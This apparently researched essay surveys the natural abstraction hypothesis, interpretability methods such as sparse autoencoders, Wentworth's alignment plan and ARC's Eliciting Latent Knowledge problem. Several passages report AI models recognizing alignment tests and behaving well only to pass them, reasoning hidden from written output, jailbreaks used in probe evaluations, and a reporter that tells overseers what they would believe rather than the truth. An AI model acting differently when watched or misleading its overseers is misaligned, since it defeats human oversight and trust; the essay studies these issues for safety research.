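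Du and colleagues came closer to testing concepts, because they used their 66 scales to predict how the brains of four people responded to pictures. In one analysis, Gemini's scales did about 85% as well as the scales from human judgments, and GPT-3.5's did about 60% as well. In another, the figures were nearly 100% and 90%. GPT-3.5, the text-only model, did worse than Gemini in both, which fits its lack of visual scales.

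### Ellipses instead of forces

A machine can also predict well with concepts other than the ones its designers expected. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

To test whether the model had learned about gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its outputs. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas for the model were nonsense and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. Three of the five left out distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave another system the true masses, positions and velocities,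 the search found Newton's law every time.

The test is harsher than it looks because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the positions gave the model little information about the force. But a model that represented gravity should at least have got the effect of distance right.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, and about 90% of the trained networks' top predictions were legal moves. They then taught each network small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board position. If a network's concepts include the board, it should tend to give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.703 and a transformer not trained on any games scored 0.708.

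The networks tended to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same next moves. This makes sense, because they were trained only to predict the next move. Agents that optimize only their next step are also the exception to Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. It learned this only roughly, which left it without a good measure of distance.

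Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, the network's internals almost perfectly encoded the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit, which are the concepts Johannes Kepler used in the early 1600s. With only two positions, the internals encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The 100-position network made better long-range predictions.

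The theory of natural latents favors the ellipse here. If you split one of these simulated orbits into two halves, you can work out the ellipse from either one. Every planet starts at its closest point to the sun, so once you know the ellipse, you can't learn anything more about one half from the other. The force changes from moment to moment, so no single value of it connects the two halves. The strength of the sun's gravity was the same in every simulation, so the network didn't need to represent it as a variable.

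These results count against the idea that a given part of the world has only one good set of concepts. They fit the weaker reading of the hypothesis, that only a limited number of sets are usable, since both networks ended up with concepts that astronomers had also used. However, Liu and colleagues looked only for those two sets, so they could have missed a third that no astronomer has thought of.

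The range of the data also matters. Newton's law explains the tides, which ellipses don't, so a system that had to predict both tides and orbits would have more use for the law. A machine with narrow experience may lack a concept that would be natural for one with broader experience.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath and colleagues found in 2022 that it had learned to represent many human chess concepts. This is some of the best evidence for convergence, because AlphaZero couldn't have copied those concepts from people.

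Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people didn't already have. They kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples and that human games didn't already reflect. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero preferred. All four did better on the further positions they tried afterward.

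So a machine can have concepts that people don't yet have, even in a game they have studied for centuries. But the result supports the claim that general-purpose minds can learn any natural abstraction once they encounter it, as an islander who has never seen snow can learn about it. If the claim holds more widely, an unfamiliar machine concept needn't be a permanent barrier to understanding, though somebody would have to find and teach it.

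Four players are a small sample, and practice alone may explain some of their improvement. Schut and colleagues also selected the concepts for being teachable, so the experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

A different chess system gives some reason to think the share of matching concepts may not be high. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) searched a grandmaster-strength transformer for human concepts such as control of the center. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift toward alien representations. The deeper layers could also be dropping the concepts once they are no longer needed, because those layers are used to choose a move rather than describe the board.

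### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Differences like these lead some critics to doubt that abstractions are features of the world at all. The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. Martín Soto had discussed a similar worry with Wentworth in a conversation published in 2024.

In the post's argument, a system's concepts depend on its senses, its capacity and its goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however well it explores. A tarantula that became president of Bulgaria still wouldn't have the concept "Bulgaria", because its brain couldn't hold it. A simple game in the post isolates the effect of goals.

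In the game, an agent moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels and can flip the color of the pixel under the cursor. Agent A gets points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Agent B gets points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the middle. If each agent has to use a short program, A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B will form "rim" and "middle". They share no concepts, even though they have the same senses, environment and memory limits.

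If convergence requires similar senses, surroundings, capacities and goals, the hypothesis risks becoming trivial, because identical minds form identical concepts.

A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that most of these similarities aren't necessary for capable minds. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful human concepts as science advanced. An agent with a narrow goal may use only a few of the natural abstractions in its environment, but an agent capable enough to pursue many kinds of goals will need nearly all of them, because alternatives such as simulating every particle require too much computation. The defender accepted that a failure of general, capable systems with different goals to converge would refute the hypothesis.

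The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it seems. The pixels start in a random arrangement, so knowing one gives no information about the others, and the only natural latent over them is trivial. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a shared concept. "Top half" comes from A's scoring rule, not from any pattern in the grid. Another commenter pointed out that if A and B played on the same board, they would need each other's concepts to predict each other's behavior. The game does show that an agent can need concepts that its environment doesn't supply, and some human concepts may be like this.

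The evidence on whether concepts depend on the senses is mixed. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine representations of about 4,442 words. Models that had learned only from language matched people on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but not on sensory and motor features. But some deafblind people learn to follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, and they can use the same concepts as everyone else. So a missing sense makes some concepts harder to learn, though a capable enough mind may find another way to learn them.

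This reply makes the hypothesis hard to test, because whenever two systems fail to converge, a defender can say that one of them wasn't general enough. To make it testable, someone would have to specify in advance how capable a system must be for the hypothesis to apply. *Abstractions are not Natural* reports a suggestion from Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, that small changes in an agent's goals might change its concepts only slightly, so that very different concepts would require vastly different goals. This would help, but the post's author hadn't seen any work that made it precise.

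### Are there too many natural abstractions?

Even if machines learn natural abstractions, there may be too many of them. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, has argued that people have many ways of talking about each other, and that several different concepts go by the name "human values". If one of these is natural, the rest probably are too. A machine could then learn a natural concept that isn't the one its designers meant.

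The word "fish" shows the problem in a simpler case. To a cook, it covers salmon and sharks but not whales. A biologist who defines a group as an ancestor and all its descendants has to include whales and people in any group that contains both salmon and sharks. Each concept is useful for predicting something. Showing a machine a salmon, a trout and a tuna doesn't tell it which concept you mean. A few more examples would be enough here, but the more similar two concepts are, the harder it is to distinguish them with examples.

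*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. Some concepts are easier to learn than others, for a wider range of efficient learners, and machines will tend to use the most natural ones. For values, it suggests that the most natural concept would be a minimal one containing what the various versions share.

A commenter objected that this concedes the point, because the machine would then learn something other than the values people wanted it to have. When asked what the minimal concept would be good for, the author said that a powerful system could safely optimize for it, but gave no argument. The objection seems right, because what several concepts have in common can leave out something essential to the one you meant. All the uses of "fish" cover animals that live in water or whose ancestors did, but knowing only that won't tell you what to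 buy for a fish dinner.

Degrees of naturalness would still help if each concept were much easier to learn than any concept close to it. Nobody has measured this for everyday concepts. The difference between people's and models' food scales suggests that even ordinary objects have more than one convenient level of detail.

### Does the agreement come from human data?

Another possible explanation for why machines and people agree is that people shaped the data machines learn from. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras designed to suit human eyes. Language models learn from what people thought worth writing down. Developers also draw on much of the same internet, so their networks are less independent than they seem. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people decided what those instruments should record too.

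The results from Shani and colleagues support this explanation. Word2Vec and GloVe, two old methods that represent a word by the words that appear near it in text, matched human categories about as well as modern language models did. If simple statistics of human writing are enough to recover the categories, a language model's ability to match them is poor evidence that it found them in the world.

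A defender of the hypothesis can reply that people put the categories in the text and may have got them from the world. But people also share a brain design and a long history of talking to each other, which could explain why their categories agree. AlphaZero is better evidence because it had no human games to learn from, although people invented its environment, which had very few rules.

If machine concepts match human ones because of how the world is structured, a system that learns mostly from its own experiments should keep concepts that people can recognize. If they match because machines learn from human data, the agreement could fade as machines rely less on that data.

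An experiment could separate the two by varying a world's structure independently of how its inhabitants describe it. One simulated island could have six kinds of creatures, so that body shape, gait, diet and call go together. On a second island, the same traits would occur in every possible combination, equally often. Simulated guides would write captions for what happens on each island. On the first, the guides would deliberately use words that cut across the six kinds. One word might cover every creature that is active at night, which would include some but not all members of each kind. On the second, the guides would use words for groups they made up.

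Networks would learn by predicting their next sensor readings, and some would also get the captions. Each network would then take a version of the puppet test that Xu and Tenenbaum gave to preschoolers. The experimenter would label three creatures "fep" and check which others the network's representations group with them. If the creatures come in kinds, the three would belong to the same kind, and if there are captions, the three would also share a caption word. The two explanations predict different results on this test.

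| Island | Captions | If the world supplies concepts, "fep" extends to | If captions supply concepts, "fep" extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six kinds | None | The rest of the kind | No consistent group |
| Six kinds | Cut across the kinds | The rest of the kind | Everything the caption word covers |
| No kinds | Use made-up groups | No consistent group | The rest of the made-up group |

The test would also need to include untrained networks, in case the networks' design alone produces the result. It should use several designs and vary the number of captions. A mixed result is quite likely, with networks following the kinds when captions are rare and the captions when they are common. That would at least show how much human description it takes to override the structure of the world.

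The island can show whether networks find such structure where it exists, but not whether real forests and streets have it. To test a real forest, researchers could send robots through it on random paths to record it with sonar, radar and infrared sensors. They would train a network to predict the recordings without any text, human photographs or parts from networks trained on them. They would then count how many examples it needed to learn "tree", and compare this with a network trained on human photographs. If both needed about three, human data could hardly explain why so few were enough. If the first network needed thousands, a defender of the hypothesis might say that it wasn't capable enough, so the researchers should decide beforehand how well it has to predict the recordings for the result to count.

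## Reading concepts out of trained networks

Suppose a network trained on a robot's recordings of a forest has the concept "tree", and that it matches ours. To use that fact, someone still has to find the concept among the network's numbers. The network must represent the concept, meaning that you could in principle work it out from the network's activity. Someone must identify which neurons or which pattern of activity carries it. And the network must use what they identify when it predicts or acts.

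A concept can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The theorem about Alice and Bob concerns only representation. It guarantees that her concept is a function of his but doesn't supply the function. Locating a concept in a network also doesn't show that it affects the network's behavior. A car's temperature gauge tracks the engine's heat, but pushing the needle down doesn't cool the engine.

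### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to read concepts out of a network by examining neurons one at a time. In InceptionV1, an early image network, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons.

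A network with two neurons could represent three concepts. A dog in the picture might add (1, 0) to the neurons' activity, a tree (−0.5, 0.87) and a car (−0.5, −0.87), so neither neuron represents a single concept. A dog and a tree together give (0.5, 0.87), but so do two dogs, two trees and a car together, because one of each adds up to (0, 0). If most pictures contain only a few objects, the best guess is the combination with the fewest objects.

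Sparse autoencoders make this kind of guess without knowing the concepts in advance. The input is x, the list of numbers that describes a layer's activity at one moment. An encoder turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to make a copy of the input, x̂:

f = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Df + c.

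ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over a very large number of inputs. The first term penalizes a poor copy and the second penalizes the use of many features. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features. The output is a dictionary of directions, which researchers label by looking at what activates each one.

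This formula doesn't measure whether features match the network's concepts. In the example, describing the picture as a dog plus a tree incurs a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder could use a spare feature for "dog beside a tree", with the direction (0.5, 0.87), and reduce the penalty to λ. That feature would reproduce the activity perfectly and be easy to label, even though the network has no such concept.

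### Different seeds, different features

If a network had one true list of features and sparse autoencoders found it, autoencoders with different random starting weights should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same text in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They then paired the features of one with those of the other to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

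Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. When they trained seven more, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

The shared features are unlikely to be accidents, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. But many of the unshared features are also interpretable, so a single autoencoder evidently misses concepts that the network represents. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted fairly well when it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

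The overlap fell as the number of features grew, rose with longer training, and was higher for the older design with a penalty than for TopK. Earlier studies, which used the older design with fewer features, had reported that more than 90% of features recurred in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but should not be treated as the list of features the network "truly" uses.

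They also suggest that features are categories that can be divided into narrower ones. If so, two autoencoders might divide the same hierarchy at different levels, and matching features one to one would understate how much the autoencoders have in common. You could translate between the two models of a random walk, for example, even though their latents didn't match one to one. A fairer test for natural abstractions would therefore measure how well a few features from one autoencoder predict each unmatched feature in the other.

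The method is partly at fault. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features in artificial data whose features were known. Those autoencoders still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so reconstructing the data fairly well is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

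This complicates the search for features that different networks share. Bangachev and colleagues found that networks often match better on sparse features than on raw representations, which is encouraging. But autoencoders can also agree because they started from the same seed. One study matched features between neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, and Paulo and Belrose later learned that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably improved the matches. Comparing two networks requires training autoencoders from several seeds on each and measuring how well each network's features match across seeds.

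### Looking for harmful intent

Features could depend on the seed and still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared the features with a linear probe, which uses labeled examples to find the weighted sum of a layer's activity that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

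The team trained both methods on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some of the new prompts hid a harmful request behind an unfamiliar jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals.

The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could separate the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's copy of the activity than on the original, so the copy had lost some relevant information.

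The network therefore represents harmful intent well enough for a weighted sum to recover it. But the network may have no single concept of harmful intent, since the probe could be blending many other concepts. Smith and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and said it was unclear whether networks have a set of "true concepts".

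The result matters more for the natural abstraction hypothesis than for monitoring, where probes work well and take little compute. A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would reveal concepts nobody was looking for, like the chess concepts in AlphaZero that grandmasters lacked. In the Google DeepMind project, the autoencoders did this once, revealing accidental formatting differences, such as closing brackets, between the harmful and harmless prompts. The team then removed those differences.

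### Two ways to draw a skull

Better tools might not help much, because the networks themselves may be disorganized. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that good performance can hide such disorder. They compared two small networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so you can draw any neuron's responses to all possible inputs as a picture.

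Two networks produce the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, using networks that started small and grew. The other was trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. The evolved network builds the skull from orderly parts. In networks of this type, a single neuron can respond equally to matching points on the left and right, and whatever later neurons build from it will be symmetrical. The conventionally trained network builds the skull from a jumble of patterns.

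Kumar and colleagues call the jumble a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as if it had learned addition once for calculus and again for physics. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other, so changing a person's hair color in a generated image might also change the trees behind them. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights, the resulting changes in the picture matched its underlying concepts much better in the more orderly networks.

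A fractured concept can satisfy the theorem about Alice and Bob, because the network's whole state may still determine the concept. But someone who located the piece used for calculus would miss the piece used for physics, and an edit to one would leave the other unchanged. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly argues that two representations can agree on everything you observe and still disagree once you intervene.

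It is unclear how far this applies to large models. The conventional network was trained to reproduce one picture and saw all of it, so learning a rule that works elsewhere would not have helped it. A language model must handle text that was not in its training data, so it benefits more from reusing what it learns. The Picbreeder network was also unusual because people selected for appealing pictures at each stage of its development.

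Two studies from late 2026 suggest that large networks are tidier than researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, helped discover some of the classic examples of superposition and now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same network size and training data. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, small versions had neurons for broad concepts such as "car", and large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

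Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Many of the apparent exceptions developed from a single original function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function. If the hypothesis is right, a network's size affects how finely it divides its concepts, which would also help explain why dictionaries of different sizes disagree.

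*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if we consider only its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. That output corresponds to a concept, "whatever calls for the word John", that only a system trained to predict text would need. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

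Facts were spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This is less tidy than one neuron per concept, but much less worrying than the skull.

### Does the network use what you found?

The direct test is to change the representation and see what happens, as Shone and Dunlap did by switching neurons off. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case with higher stakes. When Anthropic ran alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behavior was 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

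So the direction affected behavior and was not just a readout. But it may not have been the model's whole concept of being tested, and it may have carried other information too. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, and some of the new bad behavior could have been a side effect of disturbing the network.

Other tools search specifically for concepts that the model uses. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when you slightly change each input. The Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, averages many such tables to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Some positions in the text give very noisy results, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activity together, fitted a separate table to each group and learned how much weight to give each. The new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps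 a model uses in its reasoning.

### Translating activity into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes a language model's activity in writing instead of using a dictionary of features. The method starts with two copies of the model. One copy learns to turn a list of activity numbers into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into the numbers. Training rewards the pair only for recovering the original numbers.

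The descriptions still read as plausible accounts of what the model represents, and they became more informative as training went on. For example, they could reveal a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped Anthropic find cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

Nothing in the training rewards truth, so the two copies could in principle pass information through odd wording while the sentences misled a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. A concept that people have no word for is also harder to spot this way, because the description has to approximate it with existing words. Where the method works, it suggests that human language can express much of what a language model represents, though the model learned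 from human writing.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had found a full account difficult to produce but was making progress on translating network activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

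We increasingly need methods for reading concepts out of networks because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning shows less of what it is doing.

This result counts against the expectation that convergence would make concepts easy to extract. Language models learn from human text, so their concepts should be among the easiest for people to recognize, yet a large team couldn't produce a full account of them. Monitoring can work without a full account, because a monitor only needs to detect certain warning signs and can be useful even if it misses some.

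### Retarget the Search

Wentworth's plan for alignment requires much more from interpretability, because it would use a network's concepts to change what the system pursues. *The Plan − 2025 Update* summarizes the plan: understand agency and abstraction well enough to read concepts reliably, look through an AI system's concepts for a good target, and then "Retarget the Search".

Wentworth hopes that an advanced AI system will contain a general search process that takes a goal and returns a plan. The designers would then find where the system stores the goal and make it refer to a concept in the system's own world model. Similarly, a satnav's route-finder works the same way for any destination, so you can change where the car goes by changing the destination entry, provided the new destination is on the map. Whether any concept in the world model captures what people value is a separate problem.

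Wentworth describes this as typical of a large family of plans, most of which get stuck without a better understanding of abstraction. The 2025 update sets out two ways to reach that understanding.

The "territory-first" route studies physical systems and looks for summaries that suit them regardless of the observer, as energy does for a gas. Natural latents came from this route. Researchers can also use them to help divide a summary into parts, such as the wires and transistors of a circuit, by looking for components that are natural over different pieces of the hardware. But natural latents determine only what information a summary should contain, not how to write it down. For example, they can pick out pressure and temperature as the variables for a gas without giving the law that connects them.

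There is also no general method for going from a summary back to realistic details. You need plausible surroundings for a small region of a gas before you can generate plausible molecules for it, and Wentworth doesn't know how to produce those surroundings. He also wants to know why so many technical diagrams, from circuits to flowcharts, consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether every natural high-level description can take that form.

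One commenter's explanation is that people can't follow too many interacting causes at once. Methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C because of a vast number of small interactions between molecules. A diagram of them would be unreadable, so textbooks explain the computer simulation instead. Another commenter replied that rules of thumb might explain why the figure is −98°C rather than −108°C. If the first commenter is right, neat diagrams partly reflect human limits, and a machine with a larger working memory might not need them.

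In the "mind-first" route, researchers train several kinds of network on images or video and look for regularities in how the networks store what they learn. Ideally, they would discover the storage format before knowing what a network had stored, much as someone who understands a file format can open files they have never seen. Sparse autoencoders assume from the start that the format is a sum of a few directions. Wentworth considers the mind-first route much less developed. He expects it to need something like singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of its loss landscape, the error at every possible setting of the weights. The theory doesn't yet explain how a network stores the structure of its environment.

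The most detailed objection in the comments concerns this theory. The theory's standard form describes a learner that considers every setting of the weights at once, while real networks take small steps from their current weights. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place. A learner taking small steps can find it only by chance, which takes about e^(1000c) steps for some constant c. If the solution instead comes in 20 chunks of 50 parts, and each chunk reduces the error a little, learning takes about 20 × e^(50c) steps. With c = 0.1, that is roughly 3,000 steps instead of 3 × 10^43.

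Some problems have no such chunks. A network might have to learn whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd, without being told which positions matter. If it has identified all but one of them, its answers are still no better than guesses. The commenter hadn't fully worked out the mathematics, but the general point seems right. It weakens the case for convergence, because a network might never learn a natural, simply stated concept if training didn't reward the intermediate steps. It also fits the two skulls, where different routes to the same picture produced different structures.

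Another critic in the comments doubts that the search can be retargeted at all. The critic imagines a clever person alone on an island for 50 years, with plenty of food, and asks whether a small edit to their brain at the start could make them spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. To make progress, the person would have to keep asking which questions were worth pursuing, and that habit would soon lead them to ask why they were working on this problem. You could plant a false memory of a promised reward, but if you could make the promise convincing, you could probably just offer a real reward. Making the problem fascinating would be hard unless it was already close to their interests.

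A defender replied that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own. The defender added that people solve large problems by breaking them into smaller ones, so whatever solves them must constantly accept new goals. The critic agreed that an edit might work for ten minutes, but argued that over years the person's other habits, drives and principles would regain their influence, because human values are spread throughout the mind. The critic later became somewhat more optimistic about long-term edits aimed at well-defined research problems, but still considered human values a much harder target.

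The defender has shown that minds contain something that can be retargeted, but the plan works only if that thing also controls what the system does over the long run. People may be a misleading guide, since an AI system could store its goals either more or less neatly than a brain does. Researchers could begin to test this with existing AI agents by giving one a task that takes many hours, locating the activity that represents the task, and replacing it partway through with the activity for a different task. The main test would be whether the agent carried on with the new task or went back to the old one when it later stopped to review its progress.

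## Translating what people value into a machine's concepts

To retarget a system's search, its designers need a concept in its world model that matches what people want. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why such a match is hard even to define. Suppose you want a friend to be happy. You can't observe happiness directly, so you infer it from their voice, face and letters. A cheerful letter would please you, but not if you learned that someone had forged it. Your friend's happiness is a latent variable in your world model, and you care about that variable more than the evidence for it.

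People also care about things they will never find out. You may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere. Nothing you do will affect this, so a machine that studied only your choices couldn't learn how much it matters to you.

### When a concept has no counterpart

Wentworth imagines a machine that learns your values by showing you pictures of possible futures and asking you to rank them. If one future includes a genocide in a remote country that the pictures don't show, you will rank it as highly as the same future without the genocide. If other pictures show news reports of mass graves and you rank those low, the machine may learn to prefer genocides that stay out of the news. You could rank the machine's actions instead, but then you would have to predict their effects yourself, and you couldn't do that for gene editing if you had never heard of genes.

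A machine can't always pursue the thing a person cares about instead of the person's estimate of it, because the thing may not exist. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with a false belief that they are. An accurate world model contains no ghosts, so a machine using that model can't work out what would fulfill the wish. If the machine adopts the person's world model instead, it gains the concept of ghosts but makes worse predictions.

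Most everyday concepts, unlike "ghost", refer to real patterns. Examining one tree tells you a lot about others, so any mind that predicts forests well has a reason to represent what trees have in common. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another mind's world model, correspond to the ones you care about, and to define "correspond". One definition, based on natural latents, is that two variables correspond when each determines the other.

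### The diamond in the vault

The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed a narrower problem, about facts instead of values, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). If a machine honestly answered factual questions about the results of its plans, people could judge the plans by their own values. ARC considers the core difficulty to be learning to map between the machine's model of the world and a person's.

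In ARC's example, a diamond sits in a vault with a camera and many doors, traps and robot arms. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a plan for operating the equipment, and predicts the rest of the video. A planner searches for plans that lead to a predicted video still showing the diamond. One such plan lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it on a screen in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the screen, but the video it predicts looks normal. ARC therefore adds a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers people's questions.

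The reporter should be a direct translator, which finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it in human terms. It could instead be a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Label from a person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
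|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts up a screen | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

As long as nothing fools the people who label the data, both reporters get every answer right. More examples of this kind wouldn't help, because training would have no errors to correct. If the data includes a case where the labelers missed the screen, its label is wrong, and training penalizes the translator for answering correctly.

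You could get better labels from someone who operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. A reporter that simulated the watchers would then get some labels wrong, but one that simulated the operator would get them right and still miss any trick the operator couldn't have thought of. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it after training to answer as if to an ideal evaluator. No training example comes from an ideal evaluator, though, so a model that imagined a very well-informed person would fit the data equally well.

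In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this problem. They call an answer honest if it is the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. If the evaluators are always right during training but would make mistakes in some other situation, and the training method does not favor any one of the systems that do equally well in training, the method may produce a system that simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators make mistakes during training that a system could learn to predict, every system that performs optimally simulates the evaluators.

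The result for perfect evaluators shows only that a simulator is possible. Real training methods favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, so the question is whether they can be made to favor the translator.

### Attempts to favor the translator

In early 2022 ARC ran a contest for ways of doing this. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). ARC counted a proposal as a full solution only if nobody could describe a possible predictor for which it would select the wrong reporter.

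Some entrants noticed that the human simulator always gives the same answer to the same video, while the translator's answer depends on what really happened. They suggested rewarding reporters whose answers varied more. But a reporter could vary its answers without telling the truth, by using the predictor's activity as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

Another proposal was to penalize reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's activity changes only slightly. Its example is a series of thefts in which a screen goes up in one second, then in half a second, and so on, halving each time. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, and the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes" even though the ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical. The penalty fails if the predictor stores facts as something like sentences,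 because inserting "not" changes the activity very little but reverses the meaning, so an honest translation would also change sharply.

ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, and acknowledges that its worst cases may never arise in practice. These counterexamples therefore don't show that the proposals would fail on real networks.

### Why a translation may be too long

A preference for simple reporters may not be enough to favor direct translation over simulating a person. Simulating a person sounds harder than reading out a fact, but direct translation can be difficult in two ways.

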